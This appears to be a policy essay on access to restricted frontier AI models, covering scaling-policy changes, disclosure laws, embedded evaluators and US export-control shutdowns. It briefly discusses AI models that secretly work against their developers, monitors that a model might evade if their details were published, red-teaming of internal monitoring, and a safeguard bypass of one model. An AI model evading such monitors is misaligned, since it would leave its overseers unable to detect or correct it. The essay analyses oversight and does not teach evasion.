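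The new policy separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Without such a lead, Anthropic can still pause but is not committed to doing so.

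The old pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic later broadened it to cover cases where a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many readers had taken the pledge as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them. The two authors disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep.

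The timing still looks suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's first threshold for automated research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold, kept only a higher one, and dropped the commitment to make that case. The explanation may be innocent, since a company may learn how burdensome a rule is only when it comes close to having to follow it.

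OpenAI has also revised its rules as its models improved. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but in April 2025 it allowed itself to release even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the rules again (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

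Fuller objected to rules that change so often that people can't plan around them, not to change itself. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first 29 months and then five between February and July 2026, though most of the later changes were small. It logs every change and explains the larger ones. But it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to adjust or object. A notice period would give them that time without much burden on Anthropic.

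Anthropic dropped the pledge even though it was public, but publication let outsiders see what had changed and argue about the reasons, which they could not have done with an internal rule. Applicants would benefit from a public log of changes to the access programmes, since both companies revised theirs in late 2026.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all contain disclosure duties. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes those relevant to models in internal use.

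Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The developer must also submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

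The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries and a framework that covers internal use. The EU code requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models.

None of the duties that Charnock and colleagues describe covers who gets access. SB 53 comes closest, by separately requiring a developer releasing a new model to list the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on them. A security firm might learn from such a list that the public version won't write exploits, but not what it has to prove to get a version that will, or why the developer turned it down. The laws deal with how dangerous a model is and how the developer contains the danger, not with unfair refusals of access.

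The law therefore covers internal deployment better than it covers the treatment of applicants. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal deployment developers should disclose or make public.

### What applicants and outsiders gain

Suppose a small testing firm is bidding for a contract that starts in three months. If the developer publishes its criteria for access, the firm can work out whether it is likely to have the model by then. If it is unlikely to, the firm can get a required certificate it lacks or plan the job around other tools.

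De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, makes a similar argument about the US government's reviews of new models. The White House has kept the framework for these reviews secret, but she thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. Most of her demands would apply equally to a company that reviews applicants for access.

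A refused applicant also needs to know the reason. De Mooy writes that a developer "cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand", and she wants the government to explain its evidence, its reasoning and the standard it applied. For a security firm refused access by a developer, a sentence naming the requirement it failed would often be enough. If the developer had confused the firm with another company of the same name, the firm could correct the mistake in a day. The developer can give the reason privately, without publishing anything about the applicant.

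Checking whether a developer treats similar applicants alike requires counts of its decisions, because the reasons for individual decisions can't show this. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. For an access programme, the equivalent would be the numbers of applications, approvals and refusals and the waiting times for each tier, broken down by country and type of applicant.

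Suppose a developer's published figures showed that it approved 80% of American applicants and 40% of Kenyan ones. This would not prove that the developer was unfair, because the Kenyan applicants might have had fewer of the listed accreditations. If the developer also published how often it gave each reason for refusal, researchers could see whether missing accreditations explained the gap. If a category contained only two or three firms, the developer would have to combine it with others to avoid identifying those firms.

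### What publication could give away

Criminals can also read published eligibility criteria, which matters more when the evidence is easy to fake. A criminal who learns that Anthropic accepts a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws still has to find a flaw and report it. But a state agency could do that, or register a front company a year in advance, so published criteria can't be the only check for the most dangerous tiers.

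The rules for monitoring users are much easier to exploit than the rules for granting access. If OpenAI published how many attempts to chain exploits trigger a review, attackers would stop one attempt short. A developer can publish its requirements for access and keep the warning signs it monitors secret.

Thresholds reveal little that an attacker could use, because they describe what a model can do rather than how to get past its safeguards. Information about the safeguards is more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can generally describe how they train a model to behave well without exposing specific weaknesses. Details of a particular monitor are riskier, since an attacker, or even a model trying to avoid detection, could use them to evade it.

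Developers can still benefit from showing those details to someone they trust. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Competitors could learn most from disclosures about withheld models. If a developer reveals how much of its computing power it uses internally, others may infer its research strategy and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing such information after a delay or in summary form, and giving the sensitive figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. Eligibility criteria contain few such secrets, and the public benefits if a competitor copies a good vetting rule.

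Both companies also have policies that depend on information about their competitors. OpenAI has a rule for lowering its safeguards when a competitor's are weak. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it has strong evidence of them and the cost is similar. Neither company can apply these policies properly to a competitor that publishes nothing. Charnock and colleagues warn that the information can also do harm, because a developer may point to a competitor's weaker rules as an excuse for its own.

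A company that must publish what it finds about its models may investigate them less thoroughly. Confidential review would reduce that temptation, but the public would learn less.

### A public screen and a secret test

US export controls have combined published limits with secret assessment for decades. De Mooy cites encryption, where the government published limits on key length but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could measure its product and know its obligations. De Mooy proposes the same division for AI models. A public screen would determine which models the government reviews, and the tests used in the review would be classified.

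The most familiar screen is the amount of computing used in training. A bill before Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. Developers can calculate the amount before training starts, but they can also plan a run to stay just below the threshold. Further training after the main run can then add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use the amount of computing only as a screen and combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities.

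Anthropic's Red Team Access already works roughly this way. Anthropic publishes the list of evidence it accepts, then judges applicants who pass that screen by standards it has not fully published. De Mooy would limit government reviewers to a fixed set of outcomes, each with a written explanation. A developer could similarly give each refused applicant a reason from a public list, such as unverified identity, weak account security or legal risk in the applicant's country.

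### A public summary and a trusted reader

Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, the company must disclose each redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

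The policy also provides for outside reviewers who read a nearly complete version and publish their opinion of it. They comment on whether the redactions are reasonable without revealing the redacted material. The public can then learn whether an informed reader thinks the company has hidden something important.

Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic's own leadership or trustees judge the report to be significantly redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. OpenAI started a related arrangement in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first on-site assessors.

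These arrangements concern the safety of models and safeguards, but a trusted reviewer could also check decisions to refuse access. The reviewer, bound by confidentiality, could read a sample of applications and report whether the developer had followed its published criteria, without naming any applicant.

### The release memorandum

A company that explains a decision months later can choose the reasons that have held up best. Commey's release memorandum would prevent this if the developer wrote it at the time of the decision. In it, the developer would state the period the decision is meant to cover and the groups it affects. For each group, the developer would estimate how likely it is to get the capability with and without a release, and give evidence for how much attack or defence that access would produce.

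Anthropic would have had to state in April how likely state attackers, ordinary criminals and scattered defenders each were to get a model comparable to Mythos Preview within, say, six months. The estimates would have been rough, but by December outsiders could have compared them with what happened. Commey argues that without such records nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

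Commey lists four events that should reopen a decision before the next generation of models: new foreign weights, undelivered repairs, a large fall in the cost of running models, and evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to reconsider its restrictions on Mythos when Kimi K3's weights were published in July. It might well have kept them, since Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on offensive tasks. A developer could publish the period and the triggers and show the estimates about attackers only to a trusted reader.

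### Disclosing internal deployment

Withheld models have no outside users who could report what they do. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to report on the models they use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data and evaluating other models. The reports would also cover models sold to the public, since a developer may use those for the same sensitive work.

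Their questions cover the models' capabilities, how the developer uses them, the safeguards, and internal governance. They suggest starting with four that would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
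- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and by what methods?

Developers would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. They would publish a summary and send a fuller version to regulators or other trusted readers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) already describes some of the company's safeguards. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, requires a safety review before employees can use a model for practical work, and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

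To find out whether a developer gains a research advantage by withholding a model, outsiders would need to know what tasks the developer gives its internal models and what share of its internal computing goes to them. The four questions don't cover either of these.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks if nobody else can inspect its models and the systems around them. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold a false statement against them. But that threat works only if the truth eventually comes out. If a developer claimed its experts reviewed 90% of training changes when they reviewed only half, regulators might never find out.

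## What outside review is and how much of it exists

If a developer overstates how many training changes its experts review, someone outside the company has to be able to read the records and act on them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the explanation, and the actor may face consequences.

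Publication gives only part of the explanation, because the developer chooses what to explain. Bovens similarly argued that an open government isn't accountable until a particular body examines what it publishes. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, commentators could object but couldn't make Anthropic answer questions, and the only consequence was criticism. But Bovens counted bad publicity as an informal consequence, so press criticism is a weak form of accountability.

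A court is a much stronger forum because it can compel OpenAI to hand over documents and can impose a penalty, but it usually acts after the damage is done. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Two things a reviewer can check

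Outside reviewers can check two different things. In a *safety review*, they check whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. In an *access review*, they check whether the developer made the right decisions about whom to give access and whom to refuse.

A developer can pass a safety review and fail a review of its access decisions, or the reverse. A safety reviewer would find nothing wrong with a developer that rated its model correctly and blocked every attack testers tried, even if it had mistakenly turned away a qualified hospital security team. Another developer might treat every applicant fairly but have classifiers so weak that anonymous users could get the same exploits with a simple jailbreak.

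The two kinds of review also take different skills. A safety reviewer needs to know how to get a model to show its full ability. An access reviewer works more like an ombudsman, reading files and comparing similar cases. The two kinds of review overlap when a developer decides where one access tier ends and the next begins. For example, whether members of Daybreak Blue should get Astra's advanced attack skills depends on how dangerous those skills are and who the members are.

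### What reviewers need for each power

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a separate paper from the one on internal deployment, distinguish three things that a safety reviewer needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

- *AL1*: the reviewer can send the model requests and read its answers ("black-box" access), and gets basic information such as a list of safeguards.
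- *AL2*: the reviewer also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and can train it further on new data ("grey-box"). The developer shares details such as how often its safeguards make mistakes.
- *AL3*: the reviewer can examine and alter the model's internal activity ("white-box") and reads the developer's full test reports.

Deeper access matters because a reviewer can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. Further training can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show in ordinary use. But a reviewer with deeper access could leak the developer's secrets or carry know-how from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with on-site work, restricted accounts and confidentiality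 agreements.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With less than three weeks, reviewers mostly have to reuse existing tests. Access to more documents doesn't make up for the lack of time, because reviewers also need time to read them.

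Charnock and colleagues match the levels to how advanced a model is. The table instead uses them to rank reviewers' powers from weakest to strongest, and adds what an access reviewer would need.

| Power | Needed for a safety review | Needed for an access review | Useful timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| See: examine evidence and advise the developer | AL1 for obvious problems | A sample of applications | Before the developer decides, if the advice is to count |
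| Publish: tell the public what they found | AL2, and the right to say what the developer withheld | The sample, the criteria and counts of refusals | While the decision still matters |
| Certify: confirm that the developer meets a standard | AL2 or AL3, and a fixed standard | A random sample and the developer's internal rules | Before release, and again after major changes |
| Hear appeals: reconsider a single decision | The disputed test results | The whole file, similar cases and the applicant's side | Within days or weeks |
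| Stop: block or reverse a decision | AL3 | The same as for an appeal, with evidence of the danger | Before release, or before staff use an internal model |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when a deployment decision depends on the result of a review, so that level fits a reviewer who can stop a release. A wrong finding would then either allow the release of a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

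The taxonomy is much less useful for access reviews. It covers information about training data, how a model runs, and the developer's tests and safeguards. The list of safeguards may include staged access, so a reviewer would at least learn that the developer restricts access. But a reviewer with AL3 access could study the model's internal activity and still not know why the developer refused a particular firm.

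An appeal also has to be quick. If defenders have a six-month head start over attackers and an appeal takes three months, a firm that wins its appeal has lost half of that head start.

A review just before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for signs that they deceive their developers and would gain work from the change it recommends, but its point about timing holds for any model that a developer uses before releasing it. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and a reviewer can't see those procedures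 by testing the model alone.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), METR was the first to start receiving this access. The evaluators are to read details that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish and report their conclusions.

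CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted.

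METR therefore has the power to see and to publish, while Anthropic's other evaluators have less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and organisations in the lowest need its approval to publish anything. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

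Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this condition. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and CNA reports that experts think this threatens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic reportedly became more open during talks.

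Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. That would matter less if METR thoroughly checked a few important claims, but readers would then need to know which claims it had left out.

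METR's work at Anthropic is a safety review. Its right to report on Anthropic's "practices" might extend to how the company vets applicants for Mythos 5.2. But METR can't see customer data, so if Anthropic counts applications to its Cyber Verification Program as customer data, METR can't read the files it would need to review that vetting.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Their own announcements and press reports give the main terms:

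| Assessor | What it examines | Time and staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees it can talk to |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Not stated | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
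| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of such an agreement. Transluce gets access to a few models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the people it sends, decides whether to grant further access, can ask for redactions of non-public information, and sees the report before publication.

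Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research reports having a similar right in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The right to disclose refusals gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much and lets readers see which conclusions rest on limited evidence. It doesn't help with internal-only models, because Transluce can't publish its results on them.

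The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

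Outside reviewers may not be able to publish what they learn from a developer's employees. Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let it publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

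The same post quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, who saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised far more. The three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and knew how OpenAI dealt with outsiders, though they may hold a grudge over being fired.

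In that investigation, three outside researchers initially got two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Under the new agreements, six people from Apollo get four months, which is a large improvement. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, still argues that a review isn't independent if OpenAI can set different terms for each reviewer.

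None of the four can stop a release. Their closest link to that power is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce will send its unredacted report and can take disputes over access. In 2024, OpenAI said that this committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that since OpenAI's restructuring the committee can also require the company to reduce risks. An outsider's finding can therefore reach people with the power to stop a release, but those people are part of OpenAI's own structure, and Transluce's published terms don't oblige them to act. Before the agreements, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work might achieve little if developers gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

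The agreements don't cover access to Daybreak. The closest is a follow-on assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce hope to start in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results influence decisions to release models. That would let an outsider examine how OpenAI uses evidence to decide whether to gate a model, but not how it decides which applicants to admit. thezvi notes that the first four projects also don't cover the more basic question of whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

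### The White House Accord

OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether models break into other systems.
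2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Only the third layer is outside review, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a signatory could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

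All four layers concern safety. An auditor could reasonably treat identity checks in a trusted-access programme as one of the controls and test whether they keep attackers out, but it would have no similar reason to test whether they keep out too many defenders. A safety review will therefore usually miss a developer that wrongly refuses defenders. A developer that worries only about its safety audit also has some reason to refuse applicants it is unsure about.

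### Audit laws

Requiring audits by law would fix one weakness of the accord, because a developer couldn't drop an auditor whose findings were inconvenient. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California legislators have proposed two bills that address other parts of the problem.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would get a defence against some lawsuits over harm the model caused. This gives developers a reason to seek certification, but private certifiers might compete for their business by being lenient. The attorney general would then have to notice the leniency and withdraw the certifier's designation.

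California's AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That would help a developer or regulator pick a competent auditor, but it wouldn't require anyone to be audited.

Whether an audit law helps refused applicants depends on the standard auditors apply. If they check a developer against its own safety framework, they will look at capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their eligibility criteria separately, on the pages for their access programmes. An auditor could therefore find, without reading any applications, that a company had followed its framework.

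### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can do more than an auditor. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which had applied for a year without penalties. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

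The Commission therefore meets Bovens's definition in full, since it can question a developer, judge the answers and impose consequences. For safety reviews, its powers are at the top of the scale, although it will need enough skilled staff to use them.

These powers do little for someone a developer has refused access. A company that builds its product on another company's model can complain to the Commission, but only about a breach of the AI Act, and refusing a customer isn't normally a breach. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but it can't use that power to get ENISA a model for finding flaws in European systems, so ENISA had to negotiate with Anthropic for one.

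### Where the law loses sight of internal models

Laws are also weaker for models that a developer keeps to itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It found gaps in all of them, for three main reasons.

First, it is unclear what the rules cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models that a company uses "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for those built and used solely for scientific research. A developer could argue that using a model to write code for its successor counts as research. Under the federal bill, regulators could act only once a developer released the system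 outside the company.

Internal models also change constantly. A public model comes out in numbered versions, so a reviewer can say which version they tested. Inside the company, staff can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it direct other models without releasing a new version, so an auditor's certificate may be out of date within months. The EU's code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides what is material.

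The third difficulty is that regulators don't know what to ask for. The federal bill would let them request a model's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. New York's registration requirement helps regulators identify developers but not their internal systems. Neither New York's law nor California's provides for an independent party to verify the risk summaries developers submit.

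The European Commission has the same problem despite its stronger powers. Developers must prepare a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. According to Kwon and Casper, the main document covering purely internal systems is the developer's general safety framework. The Commission might therefore know far less about a model like the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra than about one on the market.

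Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent in AI, and they may well see more of a developer's internal models than any regulator does. But the developer invited them and can decline to renew the arrangement.

### Binding review of single decisions

Outside review of a company's individual decisions exists elsewhere in the technology industry. Meta's Oversight Board, which started taking cases in October 2020, rules on whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has to carry out each ruling unless doing so could break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, which Meta has to respond to but doesn't have to adopt. Meta pays for the board through a trust, so that it can't simply cut off the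 money after a ruling it dislikes.

The best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely in January 2021. In May, the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't impose an indefinite penalty that wasn't in its rules. It gave the company six months to set a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension with a review at the end. Fuller would have recognised the board's objection to a punishment made up without a general rule.

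The board hears very few cases. In 2022, users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it issued 12 full decisions on individual cases. It overturned Meta's original decision in about three-quarters of them. The board picks difficult and important cases, so this doesn't mean that Meta gets most decisions wrong. But the prospect of an outside hearing was enough to make Meta look again, and admit and correct its own mistake, in nearly two-thirds of the cases the board shortlisted that year.

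The board also depends on Meta for information. In the Trump case, Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and answered two others only in part. Later in 2021, the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users extra protection against having their posts removed. Facebook had told the board that the system affected a small number of decisions, but press reports showed that it covered millions of accounts. A body that reviews individual cases can easily miss a policy that affects thousands of them, unless it can demand records about the whole system.

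A similar board for AI access would have fewer cases, since even OpenAI's scheme for defenders has only thousands of members. It could perhaps hear most serious appeals rather than a dozen a year. But its mistakes could do more harm. When the Oversight Board wrongly restores a post, Meta can take it down again after another ruling. An attacker wrongly admitted to Daybreak Red would keep every exploit the model had already written, even if OpenAI then closed the account.

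## When the government decides who gets access

An appeals board would examine access decisions that a developer had already made. In 2026 the US government began making some access decisions itself. Between April and August it opposed one list of users, forced the shutdown of two models, approved the first customers of a third, and wrote a secret framework for future releases.

### The blocked expansion of Glasswing

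By late April, about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 29 April summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

Officials worried about security, because the model can exploit the flaws it finds. They also worried about computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was already using the model, so officials may have feared that new users would slow the government's own work. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington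 has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

No law or formal order behind the objection is publicly known, and the White House may not have needed one. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to let the military use its AI without conditions. The company had only recently begun to repair its relations with the administration and had good reason to avoid another dispute.

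The organisations waiting for access could only lobby, and they now had to persuade the White House as well as Anthropic. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 organisations after all, though it isn't clear what had changed.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the director of the NSA decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other cyber and defence officials.

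The order also called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" who get the model early (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so ordinary customers could wait much longer for the public launch.

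The length of the review was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Legally, the order directs federal agencies and imposes no duty on developers. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". De Mooy adds that an executive order can't create such requirements unless it enforces a power Congress has granted. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the scheme could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The clause on selecting trusted partners mentions only the developer and the government, and gives no role to organisations that want to be selected.

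### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

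The department used export controls, which let the government require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad. Giving the technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. According to an analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, export controls are a poor fit. They normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but this order cut off a whole class of people from an entire service.

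The government's stated reason was national security. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards on security tasks, and officials feared that attackers could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same work, and that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

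More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the model was not uniquely dangerous. But a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". Without a public record of those discussions, outsiders can't tell what Anthropic was offered or what it refused.

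Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's model. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that used the suspended models and disable or reroute it. But customers couldn't contest an order addressed to Anthropic, and Anthropic may have had few legal options. Anthropic's statement doesn't name the legal provision the department used. The main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

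On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the order.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also agreed to limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so the next developer in the same position can't use them as a guide.

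Anthropic also changed the model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging, so the government's intervention affected what Fable 5 would do for its users even after they regained access. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

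Part of the problem was that nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal would score a bypass on four criteria:

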